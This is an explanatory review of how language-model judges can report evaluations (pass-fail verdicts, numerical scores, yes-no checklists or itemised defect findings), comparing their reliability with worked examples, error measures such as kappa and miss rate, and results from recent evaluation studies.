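# Whether language-model judges should give itemised findings or binary verdicts

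## What can a language-model judge return, and what makes its answer reliable?

A language-model judge is a large language model asked to evaluate a piece of work, such as another model's answer, a program, a summary or a customer-service reply. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites hundreds of documented deployments of judges in commercial systems.

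A language-model judge can be set up to return a pass or fail, a number, a set of yes-no answers, or a list of defects. The choice affects which mistakes the judge makes, how stable its answers are and what people can do with them. A company that wants to block bad replies needs a decision, while someone repairing a reply needs to know what is wrong with it. One proposal is meant to serve both by having the judge list defects and then applying a fixed rule to turn the list into a decision.

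### One reply in four formats

Suppose a shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery and makes the customer pay the postage. A customer asks how long they have to return a kettle and who pays the postage. The support desk replies, "Thanks for getting in touch. You can return the kettle for a full refund within 60 days of delivery." The reply is polite and clear, but it gives the wrong deadline and leaves out who pays the postage.

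| Format | What a judge might return |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail |
| Score | 2 out of 5 |
| Criterion checks | Does the reply state a deadline? Yes. Does the deadline match the policy? No. Is the tone polite? Yes. |
| Findings | "Within 60 days of delivery": the policy allows 30 days (severity high). No answer on postage: the policy makes the customer pay (severity medium). |

A verdict is one pass-fail decision about the whole output. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of early reading instruction, uses verdicts to mark short answers. Three judges from different companies each return a true-or-false field with a written justification, and the majority decides the mark.

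A score places the output, or one aspect of it, on a scale. The judge can write the number, or software can compute it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible digit. If the model gives 10% to a 1, 60% to a 2, 20% to a 3 and 10% to a 4, the weighted average is 2.3.

Criterion checks are yes-no questions written in advance. A rubric consists of these checks and their weights or level descriptions. None of the three checks in the table covers postage, because nobody thought to include it.

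A finding is one concrete defect, ideally reported with its location, the evidence and a severity. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models reviewed code, tutorials and presentation scripts, giving a location, description, severity and error type for each finding. A judge can also return both findings and a verdict. In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model tries out a web application in a browser, then gives a verdict and a list of bugs.

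Judges can also compare two outputs and pick the better one. That produces a ranking, and two bad replies still produce a winner.

### Three differences that are easy to confuse

Suppose a team replaces a 1-to-5 score with ten yes-no checks, and the judge then agrees more closely with people. The team can't tell from this result whether it helped to switch from a graded scale to a binary one or to split one broad judgement into ten narrow ones.

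Binary and graded verdicts differ only in scale. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) isolated this difference in *The Format is the Filter*. They gave judges the same 15,406 responses and the same instructions, changing only the last line, which asked for accept or reject, a rating from 1 to 5, or a number from 0 to 100. Two or more responses tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts with accept or reject, and on 40–47% with the 0–100 scale. Those ties are not errors by the judge, since a binary verdict cannot rank two acceptable responses.

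Splitting a judgement changes how many questions the judge answers, but each answer can still be binary or graded. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) includes prompts that have a judge assess the same criterion either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) uses a checklist on which each item scores 1 if the response meets it, 0.5 if it partly meets it and 0 if it does not. The overall score is the average. On such a checklist, the kettle reply might earn 0 for the deadline, 0.5 for answering the customer's questions and 1 for tone, which averages to 0.5.

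With fixed questions, whoever writes them decides where the judge looks, whereas an open search leaves that decision to the judge. Hong and colleagues object to checklists because AI-built web pages often contain features that no checklist anticipates, so a checklist measures only how well the model carries out the tests it was given. An open search could find the missing postage answer even if nobody had foreseen it. However, if the judge's list of findings leaves out the deadline, the reader cannot tell whether the judge checked it or overlooked it. A fixed question about the deadline avoids this problem because the judge has to commit to an answer, such as "yes, the deadline matches".

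### Repeatability, agreement and accuracy

People call a judge "reliable" in at least three senses. Repeatability means that the judge returns the same answer when given the same output and instructions again. Agreement with people means that its answers match human labels. Accuracy against known truth means that its answers match facts that don't depend on a rater's opinion, such as the 30 days stated in the shop's policy, a program crash, or a particular error that an experimenter planted.

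A judge can score consistently and still agree poorly with human raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges score 300 responses three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave three identical scores to 97.3% of the responses and Qwen2.5-7B to 92.3%. Yet their scores correlated only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average of nine human raters, whose scores correlated 0.967 with one another. Both judges are weak by current standards, so these low correlations may not be typical.

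In a larger test, Norman and colleagues also found that two of 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly repeatable but clearly favoured answers in a particular position. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself every time, so repeating the question does not expose this kind of error, but asking a different judge sometimes does. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that one judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at a setting that makes answers vary, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time.

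A judge can also agree relatively well with human preferences but do poorly at identifying correct answers. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges using labels from MT-Bench, which record which of two chatbot answers human experts preferred, and JudgeBench, which record which answer was objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on preference and twentieth on correctness.

Reference answers also need checking. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* reports that many models kept giving the same "wrong" answer to some questions, and that these answers were valid synonyms missing from the answer key.

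### Measuring a verdict

A judge can fail a sound output or pass a defective one, and the two errors need separate measures:

- false alarm rate = sound outputs that the judge fails ÷ all sound outputs
- miss rate = defective outputs that the judge passes ÷ all defective outputs

Hong and colleagues tested judges on 102 web applications, 79 of which had at least one confirmed bug. Their published percentages for Claude Opus 4.7 work out to these counts:

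| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 74 | 5 | 79 |
| Sound | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Total | 86 | 16 | 102 |

The miss rate is 5/79 (6%), and the false alarm rate is 12/23 (52%). The judge was right on 85 of the 102 applications (83%), but on fewer than half of the sound ones. Both rates are somewhat uncertain. With only 23 sound applications, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate is roughly 33% to 71%, and the miss rate averaged about 10% over five runs of the same model.

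Papers often report precision and recall instead, and the meaning of those words depends on which outcome a paper calls "positive". Hong and colleagues treat a fail as positive, so their recall of 94% corresponds to a miss rate of 6%. Their precision of 86% is the share of failed applications that were defective. That share depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of all outputs that are defective, which is 77% here. If a judge with the same two error rates examined 1,000 applications of which 100 were defective, it would fail about 94 defective ones and 470 sound ones, so only one in six of its fails would be correct.

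Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for luck:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned passes and fails at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the table, p_o is 0.833. The judge fails 84.3% of the applications and 77.5% are defective, so p_e is 0.843 × 0.775 + 0.157 × 0.225, or about 0.69, which gives a kappa of 0.47. A judge that failed every application without reading it would be right 77.5% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

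Correcting for chance agreement can change how reliable a judge looks. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement on labels split evenly between two answers would give a kappa of 0.70. Their raw figure leaves out the cases that people called a tie, which are likely to be the hard ones.

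Researchers often report the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores. This shows whether the two rank outputs similarly, but it ignores a constant difference in level. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that scores every output 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores could correlate 0.95 with human scores and still have a kappa of only 0.45. A constant difference matters little for ranking outputs but a great deal for deciding which ones pass a threshold.

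### Measuring a list of findings

A list needs its own pair of measures:

- finding precision = reported findings that are real defects ÷ all reported findings
- finding recall = real defects that the judge reports ÷ all real defects

Suppose a judge reports three problems in the kettle reply: the wrong deadline, a missing apology and excessive brevity. If only the deadline is a real defect, finding precision is one in three. Finding recall is one in two, because the judge missed the other real defect, the postage question. A verdict of "fail" would still have been correct. The web-testing results show a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a failing verdict to 74 of the 79 defective applications, but its bug lists averaged only 43 out of 100 for recall and 38 for precision across all the projects.

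These measures require deciding whether the judge's description matches the known defect, whereas marking a verdict only requires comparing two words. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) calls this matching the central challenge in evaluating code review. In the kettle example, "the reply misstates the returns policy" presumably refers to the deadline. "A customer who follows this advice could lose the refund" describes a consequence of the wrong deadline without mentioning it. "The reply is incomplete" might refer to the postage or to no specific defect.

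Researchers use different rules to decide whether two findings about the same passage describe the same error. *FLAWS* (2025), which tests whether models can find errors in scientific papers, gives credit when the judge points to the same excerpt as the known error. If the known error were a wrong deadline in the phrase "within 60 days of delivery", a complaint that the phrase is vague would count as finding it. *JuICE* (2026), which covers cultural errors in model responses, is stricter and treats two annotations of the same passage as different errors if their explanations describe different problems.

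Hong and colleagues also count a judge's report as a match if it describes a cause or consequence of the known bug. In one application, a 3D model of a building, the known bug was that users could only clear all their measurements at once. The judge reported that the delete button on each measurement was unreachable, which matched because it was the cause. In another, the known bug was that a single click could not select a node in a diagram, and the judge reported that deleting a node did not work. These did not match, because users could still select a node by dragging a box around it, and deletion then worked. The wording of the two reports was not enough to rule out that one bug caused the other.

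How strictly answers are scored can change the result a lot. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find the gap in a research plan that would stop someone from implementing it faithfully. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 40.5% of real cases when it only had to find the gap, and on 16.0% when it also had to assign the gap to the right category. Two human annotators identified the same gap in 87.7% of the real cases and 84.0% of the artificial ones.

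Most studies automate the matching. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a program compares the file, line numbers and type of comment, which settles about 70% of cases. A language model decides the rest and can give half credit. Hong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash for all the matching. They checked its results by hand for two of the judges, and it agreed with people on 97–98% of the known bugs. That is accurate enough to compare judges whose scores are far apart, but it means each judge's score depends partly on a second language model.

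A finding that matches no known defect may still be correct, because the list of known defects may be incomplete. A study that counts every unmatched finding as false will therefore understate finding precision. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a code-review benchmark, avoids this by separating unmatched comments that are factually correct and reasonable from those that describe a non-existent bug or refer to code that was never there. Another option is to ask a model how useful a comment is. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes such quality ratings from a check on whether the comment identifies one specific known defect. For example, a fluent comment about a harmless line could be rated highly but would fail the check.

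Human evaluators have the same trouble. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped test sessions. Of the 93 usability problems they found, only 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by only one. Hornbæk, also writing about usability, treats matching as a way of making sense of the problems and does not assume that a correct matching exists. Matching is easier with planted defects, because the experimenter knows exactly what each error is, but somebody still has to interpret what the judge wrote.

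### Whose labels count as human judgement?

A judge's agreement with people can also depend on which people rated the texts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 news summaries that 16 systems wrote from 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan scored the summaries with one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the same scores with each panel's ratings. Across the four qualities, the correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts and from 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

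A weak judge does not explain the difference. The experts' average rating predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.07. From the smallest judge in the family to one 64 times its size, average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but correlation with the crowd stayed near zero.

A single crowdworker's ratings correlated about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowd ratings were not random noise, but they tracked the source article. The choice of summarisation system explained about 1% of the variation in crowd ratings, no more than chance would produce, compared with 18–34% for the experts. The crowd labels therefore gave almost no information about which system writes better summaries.

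Narayanan does not identify the cause. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, whereas the crowdworkers rated once and alone, so the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise. The study covers only one dataset and one family of judges, but its results still make a claim of "0.55 correlation with humans" hard to interpret on its own.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, tested two other judges on SummEval. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance but also suits ordered scales. The judges' agreement with the experts was between 0.48 and 0.64 on coherence, consistency and relevance, but on fluency it was worse than chance, at −0.42 and −0.11. The crowd's agreement with the experts on fluency was −0.39. The rubric may partly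 explain the judges' low fluency results, since the judges had to look for formatting problems and every SummEval summary is in lower case. A judge that marks all the summaries down for that can end up with a negative alpha even if it ranks them sensibly, and a correlation would not reveal the problem.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a judge may replace human labellers, using at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the judge matches the remaining people as well as that person does, with an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The judge passes if it meets this standard for at least half of the people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to data in which different people labelled different items. In both tests, the result still depends on who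 the labellers are.

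## Is a pass-fail verdict more reliable than a numerical score?

Some disagreement between human labellers comes from the scale and not from the work. Two people can notice the same faults in the kettle reply, yet one gives it a 2 and the other a 3. Engineers who test AI products often avoid this by asking people and judges for a pass or fail. Statisticians have long warned against reducing a measurement to two categories because it discards information, but they assume the finer measurement is sound, which the engineers doubt.

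### The case for binary verdicts

The engineer Hamel Husain argues for pass-fail verdicts in *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025). He says the difference between a 3 and a 4 is subjective, and annotators draw the line in different places. They also tend to choose the middle of the scale to avoid a hard decision, which a pass-fail question forces them to make. Binary labels are quicker to produce and need a smaller sample to detect a difference. To measure gradual progress, Husain suggests several binary checks, such as counting how many of five expected facts a reply includes. He bases these claims on practice and gives no data for them in the piece.

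Instacart, the grocery delivery company, reached the same view. In *Turbocharging Customer Support Chatbot Development with LLM-Based Automated Evaluation* (2025), Jeff Wu describes a judge that checks whole support conversations against true-or-false criteria. The company found in experiments that binary answers were simpler and more consistent than a 1-to-10 scale, matched human judgement better and took less work to prompt for, but Wu gives no figures for that comparison. Wu does report near-perfect accuracy on simple criteria such as professionalism, and over 90% on criteria that require knowledge of Instacart's business, using a set-up in which one model criticises the conversation, another defends it and a third decides. All the criteria were binary, so these results can't show that a scale would have done worse.

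### What a verdict discards

The sample-size claim is the easiest to test because it can be worked out mathematically. Suppose a judge scores replies on a fine scale, the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a new version of the chatbot raises them all by a small amount δ. With n replies from each version, the average score rises by δ, with a standard error proportional to σ/√n.

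Now turn every score into a pass or a fail at the median. The pass rate moves by about 0.399 × δ/σ, where 0.399 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre. Its standard error is proportional to 0.5/√n. Squaring the ratio of signal to noise gives the efficiency of the verdicts relative to the scores:

(0.399 / 0.5)² = 2/π ≈ 0.64

So 100 graded cases are worth about 157 binary ones, the opposite of what Husain says. The loss is larger when the pass mark is far from the median, as it is for a product that mostly works:

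| Share of outputs that pass | Efficiency of verdicts | Verdicts worth 100 graded cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 157 |
| 80% | 49% | 204 |
| 90% | 34% | 292 |
| 95% | 22% | 447 |

Senn (2003) makes the same point about drug trials. Researchers often measure something like blood pressure, then count a patient as a "responder" if the change passes an arbitrary threshold. This raises the number of patients a trial needs by at least 40%, and by much more if they choose the threshold badly.

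Real trials show a similar pattern. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026) reports an analysis of 21,435 randomised trials, of which 66% had a binary outcome. The binary trials were larger on average but had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. Researchers seem to have made these trials larger to compensate for the lost information, but not by enough. The two groups of trials studied different questions, so the binary format may not explain the whole difference.

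A 1-to-5 scale is also coarse, but at best it keeps about 92% of the information in a normally distributed score, which makes 100 five-point grades worth about 144 verdicts. That advantage depends on raters spreading their grades across the scale. If they put 80% of outputs in the middle and 10% at each end, the grades keep only about 62% of the information, slightly less than a verdict with its pass mark at the median. Husain's complaint about middle scores is therefore a better argument for binary output than the general claim about sample size.

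Splitting a measurement into two categories also affects agreement between raters. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, by MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, discusses the consequences in psychology, where researchers often divide people into "high" and "low" groups at the median. If two raters' scores follow a normal distribution and correlate 0.80, splitting each rater's scores at the median produces verdicts that agree on about 80% of outputs, but with a kappa of only 0.59. Verdicts can look more consistent than scores because one rater's 4 and the other's 5 both become a pass, even though the raters still disagree as much about the work.

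### When noise cancels the advantage

The calculation so far treats a verdict as the result of applying a cut-off to the judge's own score. Any noise in the score then carries over to the verdict, which also contains less information. Binary output can need fewer cases only if asking for a number introduces noise that a pass-fail question avoids. That could happen if a judge draws the line between a 3 and a 4 in a different place each time but is consistent about what counts as a pass.

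If true quality has a variance of 1 across outputs and this extra noise has a variance of v, the efficiency of graded scoring falls from 1 to 1/(1 + v). It equals the efficiency of a noise-free median split, 2/π, when v = π/2 − 1, or about 0.57. If true quality has a standard deviation of one point on a 1-to-5 scale, the extra noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.76 points to lower efficiency that far.

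An audit of essay scoring provides numbers to set against that threshold. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, three times each. An essay receives up to 200 points in each of five areas, for a total of up to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data. The variance of the total scores breaks down as follows:

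| Source of variation | Variance | Relative to differences between essays |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays, including their topics | 14,552 | 1 |
| Some judges score lower than others overall | 4,048 | 0.278 |
| Judges disagree about particular essays or topics | 3,716 | 0.255 |
| One judge gives the same essay different scores | 1,877 | 0.129 |

If one judge scores every essay, only the last two rows count as noise. They total 0.38, which is below 0.57, so scores would keep their advantage even if a pass-fail question removed all of that noise. A pass-fail question almost certainly wouldn't remove it all, since judges that disagree about an essay's quality will often disagree about whether it passes. If different judges scored different essays, differences in severity would also count as noise, raising the total to 0.66. That would be enough to cancel the advantage, but only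 if pass-fail verdicts were free of differences in severity.

### Severity and the pass mark

Numerical scores from different judges are not directly comparable. In Sunkavalli's audit, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores on a 1,000-point scale, while the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. Yet every judge's scores correlated between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, so choosing a judge by its correlation would not have revealed how harsh it was.

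The human scores came from online services that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who the raters were, so it is uncertain which judges were too harsh. The gap between the judges, however, does not depend on the human scores. The audit also covered 1,400 English essays, each scored by two trained raters. On these essays, the judges' averages spread over 15–33% of the scale, while the two raters' averages differed by about 1%.

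These differences also affect pass-fail verdicts. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, judged against the human scores. The false alarm rate was higher still, because it counts only the essays that should have passed. Sunkavalli then used 100 human-scored essays to estimate how harsh the judge was and shifted its scores by that amount. Wrongful fails fell to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong verdict.

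The scores made that correction possible. If the judge had returned only verdicts, a team could have learned from the 100 essays that it failed too many, but not which of its other fails to overturn. An essay that scored 590 is an obvious candidate and one that scored 300 is not, but both would have been recorded only as fails. The team would have to reword the instructions and run the judge again.

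A model update can also unintentionally move the pass mark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a dashboard, that would look like a sharp decline in the students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli tested. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

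Sub-scores are also prone to halo, in which a grader's overall impression affects every sub-score. A grader who likes an essay's argument may also be generous about its grammar. Five scores that share one impression carry less information than five independent ones. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation left between sub-scores after a statistical model had accounted for the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of each area.

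In the planned comparison, judges averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays and trained people averaged 0.15 on English ones, which suggested that judges show more halo. The two groups had scored different essays with different rubrics, however. When Sunkavalli had the judges rate two sets of English essays on the same traits as the people, the result reversed:

| | Median judge | Two human raters |
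|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli regards the question as open, partly because this check came after the first result was known. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16 across six cheaper judges, and the halo fell in five of them.

### The range of the scale

If fine distinctions made judges unreliable, their agreement with people would get steadily worse as the scale got longer. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, 25 from each of six datasets, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which has a maximum of 1 and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one side scores consistently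 higher.

| Dataset | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All items together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

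Agreement was highest on the 0–5 scale, both overall and on four of the six datasets. But the 0–100 scale came a close second and the 0–10 scale came last, so agreement did not simply fall as the range grew. The task affected agreement more than the scale did. On the 0–5 scale, agreement was 0.39 lower for chatbot answers than for sentence similarity, while the largest difference between scales on any dataset was 0.16.

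Raters in Li and colleagues' experiment could use fractions, so a 3.4 out of 5 was as precise as a 68 out of 100. The experiment therefore tested the range of the numbers rather than how many different scores a rater could give, and it provides less evidence about fine distinctions than it might seem to. It also had no pass-fail condition, unlike *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*.

Changing the range of a scale can also change how a judge rates an item. After rescaling, the models' scores on the three scales agreed at about 0.95 on toxic language and moral decisions but at only 0.74 on chatbot answers. On chatbot answers, agreement was just 0.48 for the weakest model, Mistral 7B. Scores from two studies that used different scales may therefore not be comparable, even when converted to percentages.

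### The number of points

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, did vary the number of possible answers. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here, each output takes the place of a student, and four wordings of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. For a scale with several points, the model is:

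P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β_k)))

The output's underlying quality is θ. The threshold β_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more, and α measures how sharply the judge separates outputs above that threshold from those below it. Reliability is the share of variation in the estimates of θ that reflects differences in quality between outputs rather than uncertainty about their quality. By convention, a reliability of at least 0.7 is acceptable.

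The study tested seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on several sets of criteria. The least reliable criterion was a yes-no question about whether a chatbot's reply was understandable, with values from 0.34 to 0.53. Another yes-no question, whether the reply used the facts provided, reached 0.70–0.73 with the same judges, so the low values are weak evidence against binary output. The understandability question may have done badly because almost every modern chatbot reply is understandable, which leaves little variation for judges to detect.

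Choi and colleagues ran a cleaner test by changing the scale while keeping each criterion the same. The judges' reliability for naturalness, coherence and engagingness ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 on a 3-point scale and from 0.90 to 0.95 on a 5-point scale. A 7-point scale did not consistently raise it further. They did not convert the yes-no questions to longer scales, so the step from two points to three is untested, but the gain from three points to five is in the same direction as the dichotomisation calculation.

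This kind of reliability does not guarantee accuracy. When the judges rated image quality on an 11-point scale, their reliability was 0.80–0.96, but their scores barely correlated with human ratings. Longer scales also did not solve the judges' sensitivity to wording. More detailed instructions helped more, especially when the prompt also asked the judge to reason before answering.

### The direction of the scale

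A number on a rubric is only a label for a description, so it shouldn't matter whether 5 or 1 means "excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by reversing the numbers without changing the descriptions. A judge that gives the kettle reply 2 out of 5 on the normal scale should give it 4 on the reversed one, which converts back to 6 − 4 = 2.

Some scores would change even without the reversal, so the researchers also ran the normal scale twice. They subtracted the agreement between the normal and reversed scores from the agreement between the two normal runs. The difference is the extra disagreement that comes with reversing the scale. On summaries, three of the seven judges gave these results:

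| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4.2 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 points |

Gemma was the most repeatable of the three but lost four times as much agreement as GPT-5.4. Across seven judges and five datasets, the difference was positive in 34 of 35 cases and above two percentage points in 30. The problem therefore affects newer and larger models too, though to very different degrees.

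For six of the seven judges, the effect on summaries was smallest for factual consistency and largest for coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge depends less on the numbers when it can check an answer against a source. But on another dataset, safety was among the most affected criteria despite having fairly explicit rules.

Averaging the normal score with the converted reversed score brought the judges slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. The largest gain in correlation was 0.04, and the method doubles the number of calls.

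The study did not test binary verdicts, which could have a similar bias, for example if a judge prefers the word "yes" whatever the question. On the other hand, the table's percentages count a change from 4 to 5 as a full disagreement, and many such changes would not move an output across a pass mark. The results are a good reason to distrust small differences in scores, but they don't show that pass-fail verdicts are more reliable.

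### A third answer

Some questions have no clear yes-or-no answer. Suppose the shop's website gives 30 days as the deadline on one page and 60 on another. A judge that must mark the kettle reply correct or incorrect has to ignore one of the pages. A middle score doesn't solve this, because a 3 can mean either that the reply is mediocre or that the judge could not reach a verdict. An explicit third answer, such as "conflicting" or "unclear", distinguishes a mediocre reply from an undecided case.

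Adding an answer gives judges one more way to disagree, but the cost may be small. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix the flaws in software design proposals. Three judges checked every agent's suggestions three times against points that human experts had raised, giving nine judgements on each of 39,698 items. The possible answers were that a suggestion satisfied the expert's point, contradicted it or did neither. Merging the last two turns the same judgements into yes-no answers:

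| | Two answers | Three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two judgements | 94.1% | 92.3% |
| Kappa across all nine judgements | 0.836 | 0.819 |
| All nine judgements agree | 85.8% | 81.5% |

Merging categories can never lower raw agreement, so two answers had to do at least as well as three in the first and last rows. Adding the third answer lowers kappa by only 0.017 and lets the benchmark penalise agents that contradict the experts, which reduced one agent's score from 0.304 to 0.223. The comparison is limited because nobody asked the judges a plain yes-no question, and because "contradicted" is a definite finding rather than an admission of doubt like "unclear".

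Judges are less dependable when the correct verdict doesn't take a side. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave judges a claim and a set of evidence, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a warning about prolonged use of N95 masks by people with lung disease. The dataset's label was "conflicting", but a panel of three judges answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%.

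The panel took a side on 18.7% of the 150 claims with that label. Four newer judges did so more often:

| Judge | Took a side on conflicting evidence |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% |

These rates come from a prompt that told the judges when to answer "conflicting" and gave three examples. When a neutral prompt only named the four answers, the rates rose to 59–64%. Just adding a third option to a prompt is therefore unlikely to be enough.

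Two of the four judges could identify the conflict when asked about it directly. Xu showed them the same evidence in a new conversation and asked whether it contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which its verdict had favoured one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Both had to quote a passage for each side. The other two judges often failed to report conflicts they had identified in their original verdicts, so Xu drew no conclusion about them.

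Giving judges the option to answer "conflicting" still helps. The original panel took a side on 88.7% of claims with conflicting evidence when it lacked that option, and on 18.7% when it had it. But a judge can overuse the option. Mistral Small 4, which took a side least often, also answered "conflicting" on 18% of claims whose evidence pointed one way. Xu did not independently confirm the dataset's labels, and the evidence that claims labelled conflicting truly are may be the weakest part of the study.

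Human labels have the same difficulty. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study questions on which more than one answer is defensible. They distinguish between making raters choose one answer and letting them select every answer they consider reasonable. The two can give very different pictures. Suppose 100 people rate two online comments as toxic or not:

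| | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| What raters think | All 100 find both answers reasonable | 50 accept only "toxic" and 50 only "not toxic" |
| Forced to choose | About 50 say "toxic" | 50 say "toxic" |
| Free to select both | 100 accept "toxic" | 50 accept "toxic" |

Forcing raters to choose one answer makes comments A and B look identical, although people are ambivalent about A and divided over B. The paper expresses this as O = F(Eθ), where O is the recorded forced choices, θ is the share of raters who hold each set of acceptable answers, E describes their mistakes, and F describes how they pick one answer when they accept several. A dataset of forced choices contains only O, so nobody can recover θ from it without knowing E and F.

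This affects which judge looks best. If people answer "not toxic" whenever both answers seem reasonable, and a judge answers "toxic" in the same cases, the two will appear to disagree about every ambiguous comment despite interpreting it the same way. In a test of five commercial models on toxic comments, the usual method of choosing a judge picked one that performed 34% worse than the one picked by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. Guerdan and colleagues note that adding a "maybe" option to yes-no questions removes the problem, as long as raters use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

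Instacart had trouble with its binary criterion for conciseness. Some readers found a reply concise while others found it too brief, and the judges were stricter about length than people were. Wu reports that the company stopped trying to refine such criteria and now uses them only to flag large changes. With a "maybe" option, the company could have seen how many of the disputed replies people considered borderline.

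## Does splitting one judgement into many yes-no checks help?

Instacart could have broken its conciseness criterion into narrower questions instead of adding a third answer. "Is the reply concise?" might become "Does the reply repeat itself?" and "Does it include anything the customer didn't need to know?" People who disagree about the broad question may agree on the narrow ones. If they still disagree, the company learns what the disagreement is about.

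### How the answers become a score

A language model can write the questions itself. In BinEval, a method that Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Ask, Don't Judge*, a model starts from the instructions for the task. According to NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a summary of the paper, the model first turns those instructions into a list of explicit requirements. It then breaks each requirement into yes-no questions and groups them by quality, such as coherence or fluency. A judge answers every question independently, and the score for a quality is the share of its questions that get a yes:

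score = yes answers ÷ questions

The overall score is the same share calculated across all the questions, so a quality with ten questions counts twice as much as one with five. Multiplying a score by (b − a) and adding a converts it to a scale from a to b.

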